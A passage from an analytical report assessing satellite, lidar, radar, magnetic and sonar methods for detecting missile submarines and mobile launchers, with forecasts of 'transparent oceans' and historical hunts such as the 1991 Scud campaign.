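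*Detection of Ship Wakes in SAR Imagery Using Cauchy Regularisation* (Yang, Karakuş and Achim, 2020) combined the transform with a statistical method that favours a few strong lines over many weak ones. This approach detected wakes with 86.7 per cent accuracy in a test on six satellite images. Later that year, *Exploiting the Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform for Ship Wake Detection* (Ma, Achim and Karakuş, 2020) reported more than 90 per cent accuracy on images with various radar wavelengths and resolutions. Both methods rely on hand-built mathematics instead of a trained neural network, and both were used to find the wakes of surface ships. Those wakes are far stronger than the wake of a slow submarine 100 metres down, so the scores are a poor guide to how well either method would detect a submarine.

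Research on submerged bodies relies mainly on simulation. Stefanick quotes a 2017 study by Liu and Jin, who simulated the wake of a submerged body and the radar image it would produce. The wake was identifiable under favourable conditions, but the chance of detecting it dropped sharply if the body was slow or deep or the wind was strong. It also dropped when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed, which puts satellites at a disadvantage. In Seasat's radar images, water moving towards the satellite at 1 metre per second appeared more than 100 metres out of place. For an aircraft 10 km away flying at 200 metres per second, the error would be 50 metres, so the sea's motion would blur a faint wake less in the aircraft's image.

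In June 2024, a Chinese team claimed to have gone beyond simulation by using measurements of the sea surface from Chinese sensors in the South China Sea. The Maritime Executive's *CSSC Researchers Claim to Track Fast-Moving Submarines From Above* (2024) describes the study, by Li Yuhang and colleagues at an institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, the country's main state shipbuilder. The team concluded that a submarine moving faster than 20 knots could leave tiny ripples that a very sharp radar might detect. It also claimed that its approach could work at speeds as low as 2 knots.

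Real measurements of the sea make the background noise realistic, but they do not test detection against a submarine at a known depth. The 20-knot claim also matters mainly for attack submarines, which sometimes have to travel fast. USS Connecticut was travelling at 24 knots when it struck an underwater mountain in the South China Sea in 2021. A missile submarine on patrol has no reason to go that fast. The 2-knot claim would matter far more if it were true, but the hump and Kelvin wake almost disappear at that speed, so the claim needs much stronger evidence.

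The Maritime Executive links the study to Chinese work on terahertz radar. The waves of such a radar can be as short as a tenth of a millimetre and could in principle measure ripples less than a millimetre high. Water vapour absorbs these waves strongly, so the radar would have to fly close to the sea. A drone or patrol aircraft could carry it, but a satellite would receive almost no echo through the damp lower atmosphere.

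Even if a detector worked on real submarines, a search for them would have the same problem with false alarms as a search for launchers. If a navy searched 10 million square kilometres in squares 10 km wide and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, each sweep would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with perhaps five real submarines. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably search for and track deep, slow missile submarines in the open ocean.

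### Heat and living light

A nuclear submarine pumps its waste heat into the sea. Wren and May calculate that a submarine releasing 188 megawatts, enough to heat a small city, warms the water directly behind it by only about 0.2 °C at 5 knots, because so much water flows past the hull. If the wake then spreads to ten times its original cross-section, the warming falls to 0.02 °C. At higher speeds, the same heat spreads through more water, so the water warms even less.

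The warm water rises until it meets water of the same density, and often stops well below the surface. A satellite would not detect it there, because thermal sensors measure only the very top of the sea. New Space Economy's *Can Satellites Detect Submerged Submarines Beneath the Ocean?* gives their maximum depth as 10 micrometres for infrared and about 1 millimetre for microwaves. Sun, wind, rain and currents also warm and cool this thin layer by much more than a few hundredths of a degree.

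A submarine might leave a cold patch on the surface by stirring up deep water. Britain tested an airborne infrared scanner for detecting such patches during the Cold War. The scanner detected no temperature difference in repeated trials, although it flew far closer to the water than a satellite does.

Some plankton glow when something disturbs them, so a submarine passing through a dense patch can leave a trail of light. Wren and May estimate that blue-green light loses up to half its strength every 7 metres. At that rate, light from 50 metres down would be about 140 times weaker at the surface, and light from 200 metres would be about 400 million times weaker. Slower submarines disturb fewer organisms and produce less light. Sunlight makes the method useless by day, and moonlight can do the same at night. Scientists also knew little about where and when the organisms gather, so a dark sea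 would not prove that no submarine was there.

### Laser light from orbit

Lidar, the laser equivalent of radar, fires short pulses of blue-green light into the sea and times the light that returns from the surface, the water and anything in it. A submarine may appear as a bright spot, or as a dark one where its hull blocks the faint glow from deeper water. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night. It can also detect a motionless submarine, so slowing down offers no protection, although going deeper does.

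Suppose light weakens by 5 per cent with every metre of water, a coefficient of 0.05, which requires fairly clear sea. It has to travel down and back:

share of light that returns = e^(−2 × 0.05 × depth)

Water cuts the light returning from a depth of 100 metres to about 1 part in 22,000, and from 200 metres to about 1 part in 500 million. The remaining light then spreads in all directions above the sea, and a 1-square-metre mirror on a satellite 500 km up catches little more than a trillionth of it.

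The table shows how much light from a single 1-joule green laser pulse would reach that mirror if the hull filled the beam and reflected all the light that hit it.

| Submarine's depth | Light that survives the water both ways | Photons that reach the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1 in 150 | 23,000 |
| 100 metres | 1 in 22,000 | 150 |
| 200 metres | 1 in 500 million | 1 for every 140 pulses |
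| 500 metres | 1 in 5 billion trillion | Effectively none |

A real hull is dark and reflects little light, and the detector also receives sunlight and light scattered by the water above the submarine. Increasing the laser's energy tenfold adds only 23 metres of depth, and Stefanick notes that a pulse of 5 joules would already approach the eye-safety limit. In murkier water, where light weakens by 10 per cent per metre, a submarine at 100 metres would be as hard to detect as one at 200 metres in the table.

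The laser also has to hit the submarine. A satellite moves at about 7,000 metres per second, and Stefanick assumes the laser must land three pulses on an object 10 metres wide to distinguish it from the background. That takes about 2,000 pulses per second, or 2 kilowatts of laser light at 1 joule per pulse. For comparison, laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Scanning a single strip 10 metres wide, the satellite would cover only about 6,000 square kilometres per day, even if it were always over water. Searching 10 million square kilometres once would take four and a half years. A wider strip would shorten the search but need proportionally more power.

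Cloud would interrupt even that search. Average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait, for example, ranges from 50 to nearly 80 per cent. An opponent could also release underwater decoys about 10 metres across, or shine a weak light upwards from the surface to imitate or drown out the return.

Lidar has worked better from aircraft. Wren and May describe an American airborne system for finding mines, which in trials worked best by detecting the shadow an object cast in the laser light, at depths of up to 200 metres. They also mention reports that Sweden had used airborne lidar to detect submarines in its own waters, though they did not know how well it worked. CSIS also gives 200 metres as the present limit for lidar, but that figure is a best case and comes from sensors far closer to the sea than a satellite.

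### China's laser projects

The 500-metre depth often cited for Chinese lidar was a goal, not a test result. It comes from Project Guanlan, which the Pilot National Laboratory for Marine Science and Technology in Qingdao launched in May 2018. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that the project's researchers hoped a laser on a satellite, then still in development, could locate a target 500 metres down.

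The project's own researchers were more cautious. The National Interest's *China Says It Is Developing a Laser Satellite* quotes one of them, Song, as saying that there might sometimes be too little light "to reach 500 meters and back". In that case, the satellite's measurements of shallower water would be used to infer what lay below. The satellite would also carry a radar to detect small disturbances on the surface and guide the laser. This would greatly reduce the area the laser had to search, but only if the radar could distinguish a submarine's trace from natural disturbances. Some Chinese scientists doubted that the project was feasible.

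Guanlan also has a peaceful purpose that is much easier to achieve. Stefanick describes it as an ocean-science mission to measure properties such as chlorophyll in the upper layers of the sea. Its scientists caused alarm abroad by calling it a step towards a "transparent ocean", but they meant transparent down to about the thermocline. A satellite can map plankton with widely spaced measurements every few days, whereas finding submarines requires closely spaced measurements all the time.

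Researchers at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, which also worked on Guanlan, flew a laser over the South China Sea on an aircraft. They said it could detect objects more than 160 metres down, which Chen reported was twice the depth existing devices could reach. At a height of 500 metres, a mirror catches a million times as much of the returning light as it would at 500 km. With light weakening by 5 per cent per metre of water, a millionfold loss of light reduces the reachable depth by 138 metres, so the same device in orbit would reach only about 22 metres. To match the aircraft, a satellite would need a far larger mirror and a stronger laser.

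Chinese planners still intend to put lidar in space. UNITED24 Media's *China Builds Ocean-Wide Spy Network That Could Make US Submarines Visible* describes a planned "Ocean Star Cluster" of radar and lidar satellites, which would identify areas of interest for a wider network of buoys, underwater vehicles and seabed sensors. Identifying these areas is easier than tracking a submarine, and even the wider network may not change much. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

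### Gravity and magnetism

A submarine weighs many thousands of tonnes, but to float at a constant depth it has to weigh the same as the water it displaces, so its effect on gravity almost cancels out. A slight effect remains because the heavy machinery sits low in the hull and the air sits higher up. This effect weakens with at least the cube of distance. Speed doesn't change it, and depth matters only because a deeper submarine is further from the sensor.

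Gravity maps are far too coarse to reveal a submarine. According to Stefanick, ships and aircraft measure gravity at resolutions of 1 to 10 km, and satellites typically at about a quarter of a degree, or 28 km at the equator. One set of satellite gravity products averages the data over a radius of 500 km at sea, according to New Space Economy. Even with a much sharper sensor, it would be hard to tell a submarine from the seabed. Sand waves in the Taiwan Strait and the northern South China Sea can be more than 15 metres high, as tall as a submarine.

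A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, whether the submarine is moving or not. Builders can weaken the effect with better materials and design, but can't remove it entirely. At a distance, the hull acts as a magnetic dipole, like a small bar magnet:

field strength ∝ 1 ÷ distance³

A satellite 500 km from a submarine is a thousand times further away than an aircraft at 500 metres, so the submarine's magnetic field is a billion times weaker at the satellite. If the submarine changes the Earth's field by 0.1 nanotesla at 500 metres, it changes it by a ten-billionth of a nanotesla at 500 km. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla and varies by tens of nanotesla in an ordinary day. Magnetic rocks in the seabed and moving salt water add further variations. A more sensitive instrument would also record these background variations more precisely.

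A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, which also limits detection from aircraft. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1,000 metres and mentions claims that new quantum magnetometers could reach 6 km. Six times the range requires 216 times the sensitivity. Detection from a satellite at 500 km would require 125 million times the sensitivity needed at 1,000 metres. Greater sensitivity also makes decoys easier to build, because the sensor will respond to a weaker magnet. Electric fields from the different metals in a hull are even less useful for a wide search, because they fade into natural noise within tens of metres.

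China's most recent reported advance uses a different method, a set of large coils towed by a helicopter. In June 2026, Sputnik's *China Unveils Potential Nuclear Submarine-Hunting Game Changer* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China had tested the coils successfully. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, and its headline goes well beyond the news of a test. Systems of this type, which geologists use to look for ore, send out a magnetic pulse that drives electric currents in any metal below. The coils then pick up the field from those currents as they die away.

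A helicopter-borne system that sends pulses into the sea can detect metal that has no magnetism of its own, so demagnetising the hull would not defeat it. But at longer ranges the pulse weakens with the cube of distance on the way down, and the response weakens at the same rate on the way back. Doubling the range therefore cuts the returning signal to 1/64 of its strength, and the conducting seawater adds its own response. The helicopter has to pass close to the submarine, so its crew first needs another sensor to find the area to search.

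## What satellites add to other ways of finding submarines

A satellite can help a navy find a submarine by photographing it in port or on the surface, measuring conditions in the sea that the submarine's noise travels through, and relaying data from sensors in the water. These uses narrow the search or speed it up, but ships, aircraft, other submarines and underwater microphones still have to locate the submarine under water.

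### Watching ports

Stefanick writes that navies must assume satellites can detect any submarine in port, in a repair yard or on the surface. Existing satellites with different sensors can together revisit most of the ocean every few hours. Torres and Gray (2024) predict in *Sailing through the spyglass* that surprise naval manoeuvres "will soon be relics of the past", but a submarine escapes this kind of surveillance as soon as it dives.

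Satellite pictures of ports let analysts count the submarines at sea. Suppose a navy has eight missile submarines, and one day's images show three at piers and one in dry dock. If no submarine is under a roof and none of the hulls is a dummy, four are at sea. If the navy normally has two at sea, the count is useful strategic warning. It also helps searchers slightly, because if they have a list of nine possible tracks of these submarines, they know at least five are wrong. But the count doesn't show where any of the four has gone.

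### How quickly a departure sighting loses value

After a submarine dives, the area that could contain it grows with the square of the time elapsed, as it does for a mobile launcher. At 5 knots (5 nautical miles, or 9.3 km, per hour), a submarine travels 120 nautical miles in a day. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles, or 155,000 square kilometres.

| Time since the submarine dived | Radius at 5 knots | Area in open sea | Area off a straight coast |
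|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 30 nautical miles | 2,800 sq nautical miles | 1,400 sq nautical miles |
| 1 day | 120 nautical miles | 45,000 sq nautical miles | 23,000 sq nautical miles |
| 3 days | 360 nautical miles | 410,000 sq nautical miles | 200,000 sq nautical miles |
| 7 days | 840 nautical miles | 2.2 million sq nautical miles | 1.1 million sq nautical miles |

Islands and shallow water narrow the search area further. The area also starts growing only when the submarine dives, and the water near many ports is too shallow to dive in. The US Navy escorts its missile submarines between port and a safe place to dive.

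A single hunter can't keep up with this growth. In one of Stefanick's examples, an attack submarine (which hunts ships and other submarines) moves at 10 km/h and can hear a missile submarine up to 10 km away on either side, so it searches 200 square kilometres per hour. Just 22 minutes after the missile submarine dives, the circle is growing faster than that, and after a day it grows by about 13,000 square kilometres every hour. Aircraft can search faster, but they also have to arrive early. A picture of a departure is therefore most useful to a navy that already has a hunter nearby.

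### Helping the sensors in the water

Navies find submarines mainly by sound, which can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres underwater. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. It also works against a silent submarine, but it reveals the hunter's presence.

Temperature and salinity affect how sound bends and fades, so a microphone's range can vary greatly from place to place. Satellites measure the temperature and height of the sea surface. Computer models combine these measurements with readings from ships and floats to estimate conditions below, which helps a navy decide where to place its sensors. A submarine's captain can use the same forecast to choose where to hide. Erickson, who studies the Chinese navy at the US Naval War College, writes in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that China's naval experts think their ocean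 forecasting lags well behind America's. Erickson considers this a major obstacle to Chinese submarine hunting far from home.

Warming seas may also make submarines harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 study, simulated how sound travels in three areas of the North Atlantic and three of the Western Pacific, using sea conditions for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. In most of the areas, sound faded more under the later conditions, especially in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic, but there was little change in the tropical Pacific. The later period is too far off for these results to matter in the coming decade, and the simulations don't account for improvements in sensors.

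Satellites can also relay data from remote sensors. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a seabed microphone needs a cable to shore or a link to a buoy with an antenna. Underwater drones can serve as links too. The makers of Russia's Surrogat drone advertise that it can collect data from a submarine and send them to a satellite later from another location.

A sensor can save capacity on the link by sending only a short report of each possible detection, with its time and position. But it then discards sounds too faint to report, some of which might have revealed a submarine if a computer on shore had combined them with recordings from other sensors.

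Finally, a satellite can provide a cue, which is a detection used to decide where to point another sensor. Suppose a radar satellite picks up a possible wake and a patrol aircraft arrives 30 minutes later. At 5 knots the submarine has moved less than 5 km, so the aircraft has only a small area to search. The difficulty is the number of false cues. In the earlier example of a radar wake search, each sweep of the ocean detected perhaps five real submarines and raised 1,000 false alarms, so aircraft would have to check about 200 empty places for every submarine they found.

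### Straits and trailing

A strait limits where a submarine can go, so a navy can wait for it there. Stefanick cites a Chinese study that estimated how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in a strait about 250 km wide. For a slow submarine and a large array of microphones on the seabed, the estimates range from 5 to 63 km, depending on the method and sea conditions. Two arrays could cover the strait with a detection range of 63 km, but it would take 25 with a range of 5 km. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine from only 1 to 6 km away.

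Detecting a submarine in a strait gives only one position, and the area where it could be starts growing again unless a hunter follows it. Longer-ranged missiles also give submarines less reason to pass through straits. Erickson cites a Pentagon estimate that China's newest submarine-launched missile can fly about 10,000 km. Bloomberg Government's *China Boosts Output of Advanced Nuclear-Armed Subs, US Navy Says* (2026) reports that a new class of submarine could soon threaten large parts of the United States from Chinese waters.

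Trailing a missile submarine from port avoids the need to search for it. This is hard to do secretly, because passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. The trailing submarine has to manoeuvre and work out the distance from how the direction changes, so it must be faster than its target while remaining quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the large advantage in quietness it had over Soviet submarines. Modern submarines are so hard to hear that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

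Underwater drones could trail submarines in relays, but Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. This assumes that drones can call one another from 10 km away, so a navy needs one in every 10 km by 10 km square to be sure that a replacement is within reach. Drones that last longer would need replacing less often, but a signal strong enough to carry 10 km might alert the submarine.

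### Why geography favours American submarines

American missile submarines sail from their ports into open oceans, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. They are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, so they usually patrol without escorts.

Russian and Chinese submarines have to leave from ports close to American allies, and they have historically been noisier than American ones. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines mostly in bastions, areas near home that they protect with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. These defenses make hunting inside a bastion far more dangerous than hunting in the open ocean, although there is less area to search.

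Stefanick estimates how long such a hunt would take. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, using the speed and hearing range given above. They know which fifth of the bastion each target is in, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the targets stayed still, the hunters could search the whole bastion in 63 days. Moving targets can wander into areas that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding each one is:

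chance of detection = 1 − e^(−area searched ÷ total area)

The search takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine. The chance of having found all five by then is only 77 per cent, up from about 10 per cent after 60 days. In an area ten times as large, as for American submarines, the same search would take about five years.

In practice, the defender would also search for the attack submarines hunting its missile submarines. Suppose an attack submarine takes 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors take 30 to find the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the defender succeeds first two times in three. More sensors improve those odds. A missile submarine can also lead a possible pursuer past friendly sensors, a manoeuvre called delousing.

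The hunt would also tie up scarce attack submarines. The United States had 50 in 2022, and assigning ten to hunt Russia's submarines and ten to hunt China's would take 40 per cent of them away from protecting aircraft carriers and sinking enemy ships.

### What AI does for passive sonar

A passive sonar array consists of many underwater microphones. A computer combines their recordings so that sound from one direction adds up while noise from other directions partly cancels out. It then searches for the steady tones of pumps, turbines and propellers. AI can help recognise those tones and distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat or a whale.

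The hardest case is a submarine whose sound is weaker than the background noise. The computer can still detect it by averaging many samples, as it does for a faint wake in a radar image. One way to measure how well this works is the separation, which is the difference between the average readings with and without a submarine, divided by the typical random variation:

separation ≈ (submarine's sound power ÷ noise power) × √(number of samples)

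If the submarine's sound is 1 per cent as strong as the noise, 90,000 independent samples give a separation of 3. The table shows how the operator's alarm threshold affects the chance of detecting the submarine in any one test, assuming the variation follows a bell curve.

| False alarms per million tests | Chance of detection at a separation of 3 | Chance of detection at a separation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
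| 10,000 | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 82% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% |

A search of a large area can involve millions of tests every hour, so a navy could probably tolerate only the lowest of these false-alarm rates. If AI raised the separation from 3 to 4, the chance of detection at that rate would rise from 4 to 23 per cent. This would be a valuable improvement, but most tests would still miss the submarine. If the submarine's builders then reduced its sound power by a quarter, the separation would fall back to 3.

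More noise can cancel a much larger gain. Background noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels per decade, a tenfold increase in power, as shipping has grown. If the noise in the example became ten times stronger, the separation would fall from 3 to 0.3. Averaging for longer helps only up to a point, because the submarine moves and the way sound travels keeps changing.

Stefanick finds that neural networks for sonar work best when combined with ocean physics and older signal processing, and that they still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise. No comprehensive study shows how well they work in changing seas.

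AI may help a defender more than an intruder. A navy can record the sounds in its home waters for years and check the recordings against its knowledge of which vessels were there, which gives it excellent training data. It can also play recordings of its own submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. These decoys are especially hard to tell from real submarines at long range in shallow water, because the high frequencies that might reveal the difference fade first.

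### China's seabed-to-space plan

China's "Transparent Ocean" plan would combine almost all these methods. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, describes five layers:

1. observatories and microphone arrays on the seabed, connected by cables
2. buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile-phone network or sound
3. ships and aircraft
4. ocean-observing satellites
5. an AI system, the "Deep Blue Brain", that combines the data

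Parts of the plan exist. Erickson reports that China has launched seven ocean surveillance ships with sonar since 2017, has new patrol aircraft, and is laying seabed sensors. China completed an early fibre-optic listening array in 2010 and in 2017 announced a network for the South and East China Seas, costing about $300 million over five years.

It is less clear whether the parts work together. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe an August 2025 exercise in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and ocean data in real time. They treat it as an early demonstration of the automated network China wants. Horowitz, who draws on their work, concludes that the system is still in research and prototyping, and thinks a transparent ocean is unlikely because it is difficult to communicate under water. Horowitz's reading is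 more convincing, because two navies can share tracks in a planned exercise without being able to find a submarine that is trying to hide.

Erickson expects China's submarine hunting to improve substantially, but doubts that any one technology will shift the balance soon. The greatest improvement is likely inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Further out, China has fewer sensors and patrol aircraft, so the network endangers American attack submarines near China more than missile submarines in the open ocean. It could also make China's own missile submarines safer. In *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), the US Navy's intelligence chief lists protecting them among the purposes of Chinese undersea warfare.

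### Will the oceans become transparent?

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a report by a panel at the Australian National University, is the best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide. The panel estimated an 80 per cent probability that the oceans will become "transparent" by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large objects such as submarines in the water.

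The panel listed the developments that would matter, including better batteries, underwater communications, new sensors and methods of avoiding detection, and gave each a starting probability of 50 per cent. It then estimated how strongly success in one area would promote success in another, usually choosing 75 or 90 per cent. The panel adjusted the results using 16 publications and used software to combine everything into a single probability. The result rose to 88 per cent when progress in avoiding detection was left out, and fell to 71 per cent without the advantages of favourable geography.

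These percentages summarise the panel's opinions, not measurements or calculations of how far away a sensor could detect a submarine. The panel used the publications to make 26 judgements about whether technologies that favour the searcher would succeed. It rated success "very likely" in 23 of them and "somewhat likely" in the other three. Two think-tank reports supplied 11 of the 26. A paper that used traces of DNA in seawater to detect sharks counted as evidence that new sensors would very likely be able to detect quiet submarines.

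The panel also treated each technology as making transparency more likely on its own, although a working network would need most of them at once. If it needed five, and each had an independent 75 per cent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only 24 per cent. Real technologies often advance together, so this figure may be too low, but it shows how much the result depends on how the panel combined its judgements.

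Stupples, an electronics professor in London, thinks the oceans could become transparent as early as the 2030s. Satellites would flag anomalies, swarms of drones would investigate them, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed would act as microphones. Stupples's examples include Sea Hunter, an American drone ship that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods. That shows a drone can follow a submarine, but not that it could find a quiet nuclear one in an ocean. A cable that detected a passing submarine would tell searchers where it was at that moment, but the search area would then grow, as it does after a submarine leaves port.

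In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, an earlier seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sanchez reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by roughly estimating how much each technology could improve detection. Sanchez argued that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the present technical limits, and that lidar and other sensors in space would need implausibly large advances. Only AI applied to passive sonar offers a meaningful gain, and the published results suggest gradual improvement. Sanchez's method is much easier to check than the Australian panel's, but it can't account for secret results or undiscovered physical effects.

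Stefanick expects that, for at least 20 years, new technology will protect missile submarines near home more than it threatens them. A defender can connect sensors to shore by cable, repair them and use loud active sonar, while an intruder has to operate far from home without giving itself away. The argument is weaker for a submarine that an enemy has trailed since it left port, because the enemy doesn't need to search for it. It also depends on Russia and China being able to keep control of the air and sea surface above their bastions.

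China's newest drones may weaken one part of Stefanick's case, that drones would probably lack the endurance to trail a submarine. Horowitz reports that China is testing two designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 km, enough for 83 days at 5 knots. The problems of noise and secret communication would remain.

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the Australian panel asked whether sensors will be able to detect submarines in the 2050s, while Stefanick asked whether a navy could find and keep track of a whole submarine force over the next two decades. Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger case for the period to 2036 because they examine specific sensors and searches.

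Simulations can produce more dramatic results, such as a reported 95 per cent tracking rate for an AI system. Such a rate means little without the assumptions behind it, including the period it covers. If 95 per cent of tracks survive each hour, for example, only 29 per cent last a day. The Guardian noted in 2025 that many claims of progress in detecting submarines were speculative and that most came from China.

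Stefanick's simple model also gives a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, after about six months of searching with sonar that never fails within 10 km. If the sonar's range is 5 km, the chance over the same period falls to 78 per cent. At 1 km, the shortest range in the Chinese estimates for a towed array, it falls to 26 per cent.

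## What past hunts for launchers and submarines achieved

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, American attack submarines sometimes followed a Soviet missile submarine for its entire patrol. In 1991, allied aircraft flew more than 2,000 missions against Iraq's mobile missiles, but United Nations inspectors later found no hard evidence that the aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Israel and the United States did much better against Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026, although their estimates of how many survived differ by a factor of two or more.

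### Soviet submarines

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue from declassified documents and officials' recollections that the United States tracked missiles on submarines and lorries far better than many scholars believe. Those scholars regard such missiles as almost impossible to target.

In the 1950s, American intelligence was learning where Soviet bomber bases were by debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and by collecting maps and drawings of military sites. Spy planes added photographs, and from 1960 satellites covered the whole country. Most analysts at RAND had not seen this secret evidence, and wrongly thought that the United States could not attack the bases because it did not know where they were. Today's sceptics could be making the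 same mistake about mobile launchers, although launchers move and bases don't.

At sea, geography helped the United States. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic to threaten American cities, and most had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. The network used a deep layer of the ocean where sound travels more slowly than in the water above or below. Sound leaving this layer bends back into it, so it can travel hundreds of miles and remain clear.

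SOSUS could show only roughly where a submarine was, so an attack submarine or patrol aircraft then searched the area. An attack submarine that made contact could follow its target for the rest of the patrol. If it lost the target, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again and direct the attack submarine back to it. American submarines trailed Soviet ones so often and so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970.

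The Soviet Union reduced this advantage in the 1970s with the Delta class, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from defended waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for sound to travel as it did in the deep ocean. The US Navy responded by trying to pick up each Delta as it left port, towing long lines of microphones behind ships, and developing small sensor fields that it could lay quickly. It also allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Intelligence centres combined these sources with overhead pictures in a daily report on the positions of Soviet submarines.

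Long and Green give no figure for how many submarines the United States could have sunk at once. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and had attack submarines following those at sea. He was in a position to know, but this is one commander's memory, and most records of intercepted signals are still secret. The trailing depended on a large American advantage in quietness that has since shrunk. The United States could count submarines in port by satellite, but at sea it relied mainly on microphones, attack submarines and intercepted messages.

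### Soviet mobile missiles

There is much less public evidence about mobile missiles. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to an official history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

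Analysts looked for the missiles mainly by intercepting their crews' radio messages. Satellites alone could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but analysts could find a launcher's exact position if its crew gave the code name of the site it had reached and they had already worked out which clearing the name stood for. This method took long observation and often required breaking codes.

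It is unclear how well these methods worked. Censors blacked out the two pages of the NSA history that cover the agency's part in the hunt. Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, says the agency intercepted messages from the rail-mobile SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. A Russian officer has also written that American satellites located the SS-24 by its radio signals, but the officer relied on Western press reports, so the account isn't independent confirmation. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25.

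The United States never fielded the stealthy, high-altitude drone that was meant to track the launchers continuously. The drone was still in development when the Cold War ended, and the Pentagon then cancelled it. Without it, the United States would often have had to fire many warheads at the general area of a launcher. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to re-aim ten missiles to just under 12 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 km/h would cover about 8 km before the missiles left their silos. Long and Green make a strong case that the United States could track submarines, but their evidence on mobile missiles shows great effort more clearly than success.

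### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed short-range missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Long and Green count about 1,500, including only American sorties against launchers. British and American special forces also searched western Iraq on the ground. In *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, Rosenau attributes their lack of success to the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures.

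Commanders announced during the war that aircraft had knocked out 30 fixed and 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said it had lost none. TIME later reported that a Pentagon spokesman admitted the damage "was less than we previously thought". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. Inspectors found no confirmed kills. That doesn't prove there were none, but it is better evidence than exists for any other hunt, because the inspectors could search in Iraq.

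A Scud launcher could drive five miles from its firing point in ten minutes, which left a pilot with 78 square miles to search. Pilots also attacked many false targets, apparently because Iraq used decoys and kept its launchers among many other vehicles, according to a declassified American study published by the National Security Archive. Within days, the allies put out of action the 64 fixed launch positions they had identified in western Iraq, but Iraq never tried to fire from them, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a blog post on air power by secretaryrofdefenserock.

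Iraq fired less often as the hunt went on. It averaged five launches a day in the first ten days and one a day over the last 33, according to GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon collection of declassified records. The hunt probably made crews hide for longer, which helped protect Israeli and Saudi cities. But forcing launchers into hiding would be of little use in a disarming strike, because they could still fire later. On 25 February, more than five weeks into the air war, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American military personnel.

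Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a poor guide to nuclear war. The allies had not mapped Iraq's hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews received their orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force could accept such slow communications. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to move and harder to detect. Scuds with conventional warheads also posed no threat to American cities, so the United States had less reason to take risks in hunting them.

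Their most important point is that the aircraft did not carry nuclear weapons. By Li's figure, a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 km, so roughly ten warheads could cover the area a pilot had to search. The point about communications is less convincing, because a launcher can receive orders by radio without transmitting anything.

### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel's 12-day campaign against Iran had much of what the Scud hunt lacked. CSIS reports that Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into Iran. According to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute study based on public sources, some 200 fighters took part in the first attacks on 13 June and struck more than 100 targets. The attacks killed the head of Iran's missile and drone forces, along with key subordinates.

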